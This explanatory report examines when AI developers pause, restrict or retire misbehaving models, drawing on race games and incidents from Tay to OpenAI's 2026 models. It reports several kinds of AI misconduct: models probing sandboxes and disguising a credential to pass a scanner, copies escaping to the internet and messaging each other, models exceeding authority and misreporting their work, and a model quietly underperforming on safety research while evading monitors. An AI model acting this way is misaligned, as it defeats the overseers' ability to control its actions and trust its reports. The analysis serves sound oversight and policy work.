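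People should therefore have been much more cautious when the maximum was high. The researchers had predicted, before collecting the data, that players would choose Safe more often at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. People's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, didn't predict their behaviour either. The researchers later added the 10% group, whose members chose Unsafe somewhat more often than the rest. (A figure caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the regressions and the discussion agree on this one.)

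The researchers then looked for other explanations in 2,888 choices. The best predictor of a player's choice was the opponent's previous move. In their simpler regression, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so, which would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 70%. But the analysis they had planned in advance allowed for some pairs being more aggressive than others throughout. Its corresponding estimate was less than half as large as in their fullest regression and narrowly missed statistical significance. Retaliation probably explains some of the pattern, and differences between pairs explain some of it too.

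The evidence that players took more risks when they fell behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were roughly a third higher for each step they trailed. That estimate was barely statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out the player's opening move. After a player chose Unsafe, the estimates were in the opposite direction, with players who were ahead slightly more likely to choose it again. Since Unsafe moves also put players ahead, it is hard to separate the effect of position from that of habit.

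Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether people would have been more careful without one. It gives some support to conditional restraint within a race, because players who saw their rivals act cautiously tended to be more cautious themselves. The players' situation was also very different from a company's, since they played for small sums, had no colleagues or regulators to answer to, and risked only their own winnings.

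### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game. They compared 420 records of play, 60 from each of seven models, with the 340 human records.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
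| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% |

The seventh model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, fell between the other two Gemini models. People differed from one another much more than most of the models varied from one play to the next. The researchers sorted the records into eleven common patterns of play. People showed all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's records fell into three mostly safe ones.

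The opponent's previous move best predicted what people and Claude Sonnet 5 would do, but the gap in progress was a better predictor for GPT-5-nano. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading, which fits the idea that falling behind encourages risk. But the pattern reversed when the researchers' instructions described the company's executive as fond of risk, with the model choosing Unsafe 50% of the time when last and 63% when leading.

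The models may not have understood the game well enough for these choices to count as strategy. In a separate test, a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37% of the time and the expected payoff only 17% of the time. None of the seven models compared with people took that test, and larger ones may do better. Still, the spread between models, from 17% to 83%, is a good reason not to use language models as stand-ins for executives, because the answer would depend mostly on which model the researcher picked.

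### A pause leaves the faulty model in use

None of these games lets a developer withdraw a system it has already built. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, capability can rise or stay level but never fall. A firm can pause, but it keeps using the capability it has, and if that capability is above the safety threshold, the risk continues until safety catches up. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 also applied to the development of new models. In *Racing to Ruin*, existing technology creates no further danger, so a developer would have no reason to retire it. Armstrong and colleagues' race ends when the winner's AI either works or causes a disaster, and Tan treats deployment as irreversible.

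The game in *To regulate or not* is a little closer to the decision to retire a model, because an unsafe player can be found out at any step. But the player doesn't then choose whether to give up a faulty product. In the two experiments developed from that game, players can't undo an Unsafe move or return to an earlier position.

Most of the games also make danger depend on how advanced a company is or how much safety work it skipped. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, two equally capable systems are equally dangerous, so a company can't replace a deceitful model with an honest one that works just as well. Customers in that game reward capability and never leave because a model misbehaves, so the game leaves out the commercial reason to retire bad models.

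Adding retirement to that game changes the comparison considerably. As an illustration, suppose that two firms each have a model one unit above the threshold, a level that safety will reach in two years. The annual risk is 10%, and the other numbers stay the same. A firm can keep its model and pause, or retire it, drop back to the threshold and rebuild at the speed of safety. A rival that keeps its model pauses for the two years, and afterwards both firms pace. Retiring initially lowers a firm's profits by 26% if it retires alone, and by 10% if both firms retire.

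| What the firms do | Value to the firm |
|---|---|
| Both keep their models and pause | 7.6 |
| Both retire their models and rebuild | 9.0 |
| The firm retires alone, and its rival's model has the same fault | 7.4 |
| The firm retires alone, and only its own model was faulty | 8.9 |

When both models are faulty, retiring together is worth much more to the firms than pausing together, because it removes an 18% chance of disaster over the two years. Retiring alone is slightly worse than pausing, because the rival's model could still cause a disaster, so this result also supports conditional restraint.

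When only one model is faulty, its developer does better by retiring it, even if there is no agreement and its rival gives up nothing. But if retiring the model also permanently lowered the developer's profits by more than about 17% after the two years, the developer would do better to keep the model and accept the risk.

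## What developers did when released models misbehaved

Developers have usually acted within days when a chatbot misbehaved badly in public. Most often they restricted the model or went back to an earlier version, and kept the product on the market. The five cases below are too few and too varied to isolate the effect of competition, but they show other factors that influenced each decision.

| Case | Fault | Who noticed | Response | Earlier version ready? | Rivals |
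|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Tay, March 2016 | Racist posts | The public | Withdrew it within a day | No, but no business depended on it | No sales at stake |
| Microsoft's Bing chatbot, February 2023 | Hostile and manipulative replies | Early users and journalists | Capped the length of chats ten days after launch | No earlier chatbot, though ordinary search still worked | Google far ahead in search |
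| OpenAI's GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Flattery, support for bad ideas | Some testers felt uneasy, then users complained | New instructions after two days, full rollback after about four | Yes | Several close |
| xAI's Grok, July 2025 | Praise for Hitler | Users of X | Turned off text replies on X within a day | Yes | Several close |
| xAI's Grok, January 2026 | Sexualised pictures of real people | Users and the people pictured | Restricted image editing in two steps, on 9 and 14 January | Not needed, since xAI could block one function | Several close |

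### Tay and Sydney

Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter in March 2016, as a chatbot to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. Microsoft wrote in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) that it had built in filters, run user studies and stress-tested the bot, but within 24 hours a group of users exploited a weakness in a coordinated attack. The BBC's *Tay* described the resulting chatbot as a Holocaust-denying racist. Microsoft took Tay offline and promised to bring it back only when the company was confident it could better anticipate such attacks.

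Seven years later, Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. It ran on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 and had the internal code name Sydney. A week after the launch, Pringle (2023) reported the first complaints in *Microsoft's ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting 'unhinged' and argumentative, some users say*. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* recalls that the chatbot plotted ways around its restrictions and tried to persuade a New York Times columnist to leave his marriage. The article also summarises a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft not to rush the launch without training the model further. Microsoft went ahead, although OpenAI had expected that reducing bizarre and inaccurate answers would take time.

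Microsoft didn't withdraw its Bing chatbot. It reported in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* that 71% of users' ratings of the AI answers were positive. It traced the misbehavior to chats of 15 or more questions, in which the model could lose track of what it was answering or copy the user's tone. Microsoft also argued that it had to develop the product in public because "this can't be done solely in the lab".

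Microsoft then limited users to five questions per chat and 50 per day, as it announced in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*. The per-chat cap was well below the length at which the chatbot had started to misbehave, and it had little effect on most users. The company's data showed that the vast majority found their answers within five questions, and only about 1% of chats ran to 50 messages or more. Microsoft also made the chatbot refuse personal questions, even "How are you?", according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back*.

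Microsoft began to loosen the restrictions after five days. Users had asked for longer chats, and the company raised the limits to six questions per chat and 60 per day, according to Search Engine Land's *Bing limits chat sessions*. In May, less than three months after the launch, Microsoft opened the chatbot to everyone without a waiting list and announced saved chat histories, according to its *Announcing the next wave of AI innovation* (2023).

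Microsoft had a strong competitive reason to keep the Bing chatbot. An Associated Press report from the launch, *Microsoft CEO says it's important for AI to have 'human preferences'* (O'Brien, 2023), described Bing as trailing far behind Google. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, hoped that Google would respond, and said "I want people to know that we made them dance" (Fortune, 2023). Withdrawing the chatbot two weeks later would have embarrassed Microsoft and ended its best chance in years of taking search business from Google.

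But the two chatbots differed in other ways. When Tay appeared, Fortune (2016) noted that bots of this kind were still research projects and might never become products, so Microsoft gave up little or no income by withdrawing it. Under the decision rule, the cost of withdrawal was therefore close to zero, and almost any damage to the company's reputation was enough to justify it. Tay also posted in public, while Bing replied to one person at a time, and at first only to people Microsoft had let into a limited preview. A cap on the number of questions dealt with much of Bing's problem, whereas anyone could have repeated the attack on Tay until Microsoft fixed the weakness.

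The contrast with Tay is only weak evidence that competition kept Sydney in use, because a monopolist might well also have kept a popular chatbot that misbehaved mainly in long chats. The launch is better evidence of competition's influence. Microsoft badly wanted to surprise a rival, and it didn't delay the launch despite a specific warning from the company that built the model.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

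OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of how a faulty model got past the company's tests. The model was an update to GPT-4o, which powered ChatGPT at the time. Late in training, OpenAI has a model write answers to prompts, scores the answers with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

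People often give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal from these ratings, together with changes to the model's memory and training data, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

Some invented numbers show how easily this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 7 on the main signal and 5 in users' ratings, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If the ratings make up a tenth of the total reward, the honest answer wins by 6.8 to 6.3. If they make up three tenths, the flattering answer wins by 6.9 to 6.4. The two answers tie when the ratings make up one fifth, a fairly small share, because the flattering answer gains 4 points in the ratings and loses only 1 on the main signal.

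The update then did well in OpenAI's tests. None of the company's pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, although its researchers had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions with those of users on the old one. The users seemed to like the update. But thumbs ratings are one of the measures OpenAI uses in such tests, and it had trained the update partly on those ratings, so a good result was to be expected whether or not the answers had improved.

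After talking to the model, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Their concern was about tone and style, and they didn't explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold the update back because of these impressions, despite good test results and contented users. It launched the update, and later said this was the wrong decision.

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT‑4o on Thursday 24 April 2025, and it reached all users the next day. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday OpenAI could see from users' feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process it spread over about 24 hours to keep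 the service stable. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a fault lasting a few days reached a great many people.

This case supports both sides of the argument about customers. Users' approval helped create the fault and then persuaded OpenAI to release the update, as critics of the commercial argument would predict for a fault that customers enjoy. Public complaints then helped get the update removed within days, and OpenAI thanked the people who had spoken up. The two reactions are compatible. A person rating a single pleasant answer has little reason to object to it, but people who compared many such answers, or saw the most absurd ones on social media, were probably quicker to see the pattern. OpenAI concluded that it had relied too much on short-term feedback.

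The speed of the reversal is weaker evidence of OpenAI's willingness to make sacrifices, because this sacrifice was small. The earlier version was ready, customers had been happily using it a week before, and no one had had time to build anything on the new one. OpenAI then made a more demanding promise to block launches over problems such as deception, even when the evidence was a matter of judgement and the A/B tests looked good. It acted in line with that promise 17 months later, when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra for misbehaviour.

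### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

The rollback removed one update and left GPT-4o in use. OpenAI took the whole model out of ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. This was routine replacement, not a response to misbehaviour. Willison (2025) noted that the older models disappeared from customers' accounts as soon as GPT-5 arrived, with no transition period.

Many users were furious that OpenAI had removed GPT-4o. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post, with 10,000 upvotes, in which a user said the model had a warmth that felt human and had helped them through anxiety and depression. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reports that some customers cancelled their subscriptions. Within days Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed to bring the model back for paying customers and to watch how much they used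 it. By 12 August all paying customers had it again, with a promise of plenty of notice before any future removal.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reported that the company cited low use, with only 0.1% of users still choosing the model on a given day. Fortune (2026) estimated that this could still mean about 100,000 people. Some of them protested again. They disliked the newer GPT-5.2 partly because it had more safeguards, which check for signs of health problems and discourage the kind of relationship these users had formed with GPT-4o.

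By then OpenAI also faced eight lawsuits alleging that GPT-4o's affirming replies had contributed to suicides and mental health crises. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026), presents the retirement as a response to this harm. OpenAI did not give that reason, but the lawsuits may still have influenced the decision, since a company defending itself in court has good reason to avoid an explanation that could be read as an admission.

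OpenAI retired even GPT-4o in stages. Business and education customers could use it inside their customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to an OpenAI help page. When OpenAI announced the retirement in January, it also left the model available through its API, which other companies use to build products on OpenAI's models.

Customers who become attached to a model can therefore make it harder to retire. These customers were individuals who liked the model's company, whereas the usual worry is about businesses that have built products on a model. The trait they valued was close to the one that had caused the trouble in April, since people easily grow fond of an agreeable model that rarely challenges them. A developer that removes such a model risks losing its most loyal customers to rivals.

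In August, OpenAI gave way to a protest over its removal of GPT-4o, a change it had made for its own convenience. It solved this problem by waiting six months, until few people still used the model. Waiting works for an ageing product, but it would be useless against an urgent danger. However, OpenAI might have resisted the protest if it had removed the model because it thought the model was dangerous.

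### Grok's two restrictions

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to users' posts on Musk's social network X. On 8 July 2025, it praised Hitler in some replies and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and turned off Grok's text replies on X the same day. The company apologized on 12 July and blamed a change to the code around the model. It said that for 16 hours, old instructions had led Grok to echo the posts it was replying to, including extremist ones. xAI removed that code.

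No regulator forced this first restriction. xAI had already acted when a Turkish court ordered a block on some of Grok's posts on 9 July. Competition doesn't seem to have delayed the response either, though xAI still launched its next model, Grok 4, on 9 July. If xAI's explanation is right, the fault lay outside the model, so the company could fix it without giving up anything it sold.

The second case was harder for xAI because some users wanted what Grok was doing. From late December 2025, people on X asked it to alter photographs of women, and in some cases children, to show them in bikinis or less. Grok often did so. On 2 January 2026 India's IT ministry ordered X to prevent Grok from generating nudity or sexualised content. On 9 January xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of people who could misuse it but also made it a paid feature. Indonesia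 blocked Grok the next day, and Malaysia soon followed. On 12 January Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation of X. Two days later X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing for any user, including subscribers.

India's order and the timing strongly suggest that pressure from governments brought this final restriction about. xAI's first step after the order had been much weaker, and its customers had little reason to leave, since other people suffered the harm. (In the terms used earlier, the fault was also closer to a dangerous capability than to misbehaviour, since Grok was obeying its users.)

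Both times, xAI restricted a function and kept the model. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) moved xAI down from fourth place to seventh and gave it a failing grade. The grade covers much more than these two incidents, so it can't be used to judge how well xAI handled them.

### A research model that OpenAI switched off

OpenAI appears to have permanently retired at least one model because of its behavior. After the break-in at Hugging Face, Altman spoke to reporters at the US Congress. One reporter's notes, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*, include the line "rogue model has been deactivated permanently". The notes don't identify the model, but Altman was presumably referring to the break-in.

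If so, this goes further than anything that happened to Tay's successors or to GPT-4o, since it would end internal use as well. It was also much easier in one respect, because the models behind the break-in were running in OpenAI's research systems and had no paying customers. OpenAI may have lost some help with its research, but it is unclear from the notes how much, or whether a similar model took over the work. "Deactivated" also doesn't mean that OpenAI deleted the weights.

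### Published plans for taking a model offline

A company that has planned for a shutdown can act faster, and can keep an earlier version ready so that customers lose less. It can also decide what would justify a shutdown before anyone knows how much money the model will make. In August 2026, Guidelight AI Standards, which assesses AI companies' safety practices, graded five developers on what they had published about such plans and five related practices.

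Guidelight scored each practice from 0 (not implemented) to 5 (fully implemented). The practices are logging, effective monitoring, "gated actions", "circuit breaking", review by outsiders, and a containment plan, which covers what a company would do if a model escaped its control. Digital Matters' *An AI Containment Plan Is Held to a Lower Bar* (2026) reproduces the overall grades. Anthropic and OpenAI tied for first with a C+, each averaging 2.5. Google averaged 1.5 and xAI 0.83, both in the D range, and Meta failed with 0.67.

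On the containment plan alone, OpenAI scored highest, with 3 out of 5, and Anthropic and Meta scored lowest. Digital Matters points out that news coverage had widely presented these scores as the overall result, which made Anthropic look like one of the worst companies when it was tied for best. The overall figures match simple averages of six scores. If Guidelight calculated them that way, Anthropic must have done better than OpenAI on the other five practices combined.

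Anthropic scored lower than OpenAI because its August risk report didn't mention limiting a model's deployment as a response to a misalignment incident. The omission is surprising because Anthropic's own policy allows it to pause at any time. According to Scott's secondhand account in *When AI Fails, Who Decides Whether to Pull the Plug?*, OpenAI scored higher mostly because it had recently paused some of its work after the Hugging Face break-in and had described the steps it took.

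These grades reflect what companies have published, and several companies told Guidelight or reporters that they had undisclosed measures. A missing document is therefore weak evidence that a company would hesitate. Even so, Steven Adler, Guidelight's chief scientist and a former safety researcher at OpenAI, was "surprised by how little" the companies had written about handling a very serious incident.

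Companies may have legal reasons to commit to so little in writing. Scott cites a lawyer who told TechCrunch that a company that breaks a very specific promise could face a claim for deceptive marketing. A vague plan reduces that risk, but it also leaves managers free to decide in the middle of a crisis, when they see most clearly what they would lose by retiring the model.

Other industries have had to accept this legal risk. Digital Matters compares AI developers with hosting companies and payment processors, whose rules for responding to incidents include fixed deadlines and annual tests. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had originally opposed, by adding monitoring of models during training and better cybersecurity. Those additions would help a company notice an escape sooner, but neither would require it to decide in advance when to take a model offline.

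A containment plan also addresses a narrower problem than most of those described here. It covers a model that has escaped its developer's control, an emergency few executives would want to ignore. A company could have an excellent containment plan and still have no rule about a popular model that flatters its users or sometimes lies to them about its work.

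## Models shipped, paused and cancelled before release in 2025 and 2026

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the outside evaluator Apollo Research tested an early version and found that it schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against deploying it, even internally. Anthropic trained the model further, judged the problem largely fixed, and released it, including Apollo's advice in the system card. The further training took some time, but Anthropic could still sell the model.

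OpenAI's decisions in 2026 make a better comparison, because a single company made them within a few months while facing much the same rivals. It suspended a research model and later restored it, cut off access to another, delayed GPT-6 Astra, cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra and released GPT-6.2 Astra. Competitive pressure was constant, so something else must explain most of the differences between these decisions.

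### A research model that wouldn't give up

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known mathematical claim. The company had designed the model to work alone for very long periods. A limited group of staff used it under monitoring, and it soon behaved in ways that OpenAI's tests had not revealed.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes two examples of a model getting around restrictions. In the first, staff asked the model to work on a public benchmark and post its results only on Slack. The benchmark's instructions were to post results on a public website, so the model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and posted its results there. In the second, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked it, the model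 disguised a credential to get past the scanner. It disclosed this in both its reasoning and its comments to the user.

Earlier models had stopped when they met such obstacles. The persistence that made the new model good at mathematics also made it look for ways around restrictions, so OpenAI could not easily remove the fault without losing something it valued.

OpenAI suspended access and turned the incidents into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, because models had been getting worse at this as they worked. A new monitor looked at the whole course of a task, since each step could seem acceptable when the overall result was not. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. (The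 model didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays, so they were an imperfect test.)

By 20 July, limited access had been back for several weeks, and OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in that time. The episode shows that OpenAI would interrupt its own use of a valuable model, but also that it wanted to repair the problem and resume using the model.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

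Also on 20 July, OpenAI's security staff connected unusual activity in the company's systems to an intrusion that Hugging Face had disclosed four days earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the intrusion to a research model that it calls Internal Model 1.

OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with many of its usual safeguards turned off. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Copies of Internal Model 1 that were stuck on a task found a way onto the internet. They left messages for one another in shared software and searched other companies' systems for answers. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% were among the 198 unsolved ones.

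Most of these copies had already got the right answer by cheating by then, but they kept going because they believed the grader would also check how they had got it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. One of its teams saw copies exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July didn't understand why this mattered. OpenAI later calculated that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. It had not applied that kind of monitoring to these tests.

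GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's customers were using, played a smaller part in the incident. It reproduced one of the attacks and copied some private test data from Hugging Face to a public page.

OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 Sol on sale, but wrote in an update on 28 July that it had deactivated the research model, encrypted it and closed it to researchers (OpenAI, 2026). The research model is presumably the "rogue model" that Altman described as permanently deactivated. If so, OpenAI still has an encrypted copy and could in principle bring it back.

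OpenAI had a reasonable case for keeping Sol. In later tests, the instructions and software that surround its commercial models made attacks on computer infrastructure more than 100 times less likely. But the research model that OpenAI gave up had misbehaved more than Sol and also brought in no sales, so it's unclear from the incident which of these mattered more. OpenAI did lose a model it had described as even more capable than Sol, though it was training several other research models and had Astra almost ready.

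### The August delay

OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this late stage of training, a model earns rewards for good results. OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer, restarting it on 28 August after tightening security. A spokesperson said that the pause and extra safety work had delayed Astra's release by "a certain number of weeks" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*). According to Fortune (2026), work on customer products continued.

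OpenAI chose to delay without waiting for its closest rival to do the same. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that Anthropic had insisted days earlier that its own safety measures made slowing down unnecessary. Both companies were preparing to go public, a time when falling behind would be especially awkward. The delay is therefore an example of unilateral restraint, though it was short and followed a very embarrassing incident.

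OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the Astra hacking abilities that worried it. Forlini reports that the company saw sales of AI for defending computer systems as a critical source of revenue. OpenAI resolved the conflict by giving only a small group of testers full access to those abilities at first.

### GPT-6 Astra: better behaved, harder to check

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and claimed that it surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) described OpenAI as trying to regain the initiative at the time.

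The evidence on Astra's alignment was mostly good. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which monitors raised about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour by Astra as by GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also did far better than Sol in the test based on the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI gives two failure rates for Sol on that test, 56% in its earlier safety update and 48% in the release announcement, possibly because it ran different versions of the test.

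But Astra was also better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, and less likely to write anything incriminating there. When testers told it to do badly on purpose without getting caught, it could do so. When they asked it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, it could sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI stressed that these findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that it had seen no sign of Astra hiding messages in ordinary text.

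Lower monitorability makes the improvement in alignment harder to interpret. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Sol seriously misbehaves in 10 of every 1,000 tasks and the monitor catches 90% of these cases, so it flags 9. For Astra, it flags half as many, an average of 4.5 per 1,000 tasks.

| Share of Astra's misbehaviour that the monitor catches | Actual cases per 1,000 tasks | Improvement over Sol |
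|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | Half as many |
| 60% | 7.5 | A quarter fewer |
| 45% | 10 | None |

The improvement would disappear completely only if the monitor missed more than half of Astra's misbehaviour. That seems unlikely, because monitors check a model's actions as well as its written reasoning, and the test based on the break-in records actions even when the reasoning looks innocent. But Transformer reported that Astra was remarkably aware of being tested, which weakens the evidence from that test.

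Competition may make models harder to monitor. Astra does some of its reasoning inside the network instead of writing it out. ZURB quotes Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, who warned of "a race to the bottom on architectures". If hidden reasoning makes a model faster or cheaper, every developer has a reason to adopt it, and developers that do will have less evidence about which models to retire. OpenAI says the fall in Astra's monitorability has little or nothing to do with this technique.

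OpenAI could still defend the release on safety grounds. If it had withheld Astra, customers would have kept using Sol, which did worse in most of OpenAI's alignment tests. OpenAI had also added monitoring. If a monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may have to review the action before the model continues.

### Internal work stops while products keep running

On 20 September, an AI agent in a training run was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network filter and reached a public chatbot on the live internet. OpenAI had assumed in its safety case that the model could not do this, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

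Monitoring worked much better this time. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that the system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, which reached human reviewers 3 minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run and decided never to resume it. The run had already been penalising this sort of escape, so OpenAI planned to start again with more alignment training.

OpenAI then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any internal work in which the models used tools. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the whole pause from 20 September to 1 October. ChatGPT and the service for outside developers ran normally throughout.

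OpenAI stopped the internal work and left its products alone, which was the reverse of the usual worry about internal use. The danger was in the internal work because the company's most capable models had not yet left OpenAI. For the same reason, the pause delayed research but lost no immediate sales.

OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing other incidents. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company's agents had gone beyond their instructions while gathering information from government websites during the summer. In one case they took public information from the US financial regulator's site and posted it elsewhere online. The agents do not appear to have disclosed private information. Lawmakers were pressing AI companies to slow down, but President Trump said the country would not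 be "putting on brakes". OpenAI therefore had no reason to expect the federal government to make its rivals pause too.

### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

Three days later, on 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). OpenAI confirmed this the same day. It had planned to bring the model to ChatGPT and Codex in October, and Gangwar thought it might have announced the model at its developer conference on 29 September.

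GPT-6.1 Astra was better than OpenAI's earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But it was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It also exceeded its authority more often than GPT-6 Astra, continuing with tasks when it should have asked for permission and sometimes using outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

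Exceeding authority and misreporting make each other worse. When a model exceeds its authority and reports it, the user can often undo the damage and give clearer instructions next time. But if the model also misreports what it did, the user may never find out about the damage.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had improved in some other areas but did not meet the company's standard in these two. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and "avoiding laziness" when it meets difficulties (Sunil, 2026, *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety concerns*).

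Suppose a model meets an obstacle in 20 of every 100 tasks, and its user would approve of the obvious way around it in 12 of those cases. A model that always pushes on finishes every task but oversteps 8 times. A model that always stops never oversteps but abandons 12 tasks it could have finished. Asking for permission every time avoids both problems, but the user has to answer 20 questions. Customers want a model that can tell when the user would approve, but a developer that trains hard for finished tasks will tend to get one that always pushes on.

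OpenAI said it would focus on making future models safer, and that it expected them to be even more capable. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) found no new release date in the newspaper reports. Gangwar pointed out that OpenAI could still release the model later.

It is not publicly known whether OpenAI's staff continued to use GPT-6.1 Astra. Jain said the company wanted development to be safe both internally and for users, but had "an extremely high bar" for models it shipped. This suggests that a model could fall short of the standard for release and still be good enough for internal use. GPT-6.1 Astra was presumably one of OpenAI's most capable models, in which case the wider pause would have stopped most internal use of it until 1 October. After that date, OpenAI could have resumed using it for research without anyone outside the company knowing.

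OpenAI probably lost a modest amount of revenue by holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6 Astra was 25 days old when the news broke, and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and Luna only the week before, so its customers could already buy new models that count as substitutes under the decision rule. If GPT-6.1 Astra would have increased the company's revenue of about $50 billion a year by 5%, a six-week delay would cost about $290 million, or 0.6% of a year's revenue. The loss could have been larger if big customers had been waiting for the new model before choosing a supplier.

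Outside experts had reservations about OpenAI's decision to cancel the model. Kate Devlin of King's College London told the Guardian it was a reminder that companies, not regulators, still decide what is safe. David Krueger of the University of Montreal approved of the cancellation but said it did little to ease his fears, because nobody can reliably predict or prevent misbehaviour. Devlin's point bears most directly on developers' willingness to retire models, since no law required OpenAI to cancel this one and a company in a weaker position could have released it despite the same results.

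### What OpenAI found out about GPT-6 Astra afterwards

On 4 November, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, the model it had called its most aligned, had been doing worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. To measure this, OpenAI gave the model matched coding tasks, describing one version as safety research and the other as research to make models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the other. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no difference.

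OpenAI linked the drop to Astra's ethical doubts. Some of the tasks involved work such as teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI thought an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of them. But Astra concealed what it was doing, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The difference grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

GPT-6 Astra misled people about its work, a fault similar to one of those for which OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra five weeks before this finding. But there is no sign that OpenAI withdrew or restricted GPT-6 Astra because of the finding, and by mid-November it had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. It is unknown whether staff stopped giving GPT-6 Astra safety research.

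OpenAI might have cancelled GPT-6 Astra if it had known about this in August, but by November the model had been on sale for two months. The fault also harmed OpenAI's own research and gave ordinary customers little to complain about. But it could matter a good deal for later models, because a company that relies on AI to find and repair faults in its next model will do so more slowly if the AI is quietly holding back, and may think the problem is just hard.

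### GPT-6.2 Astra

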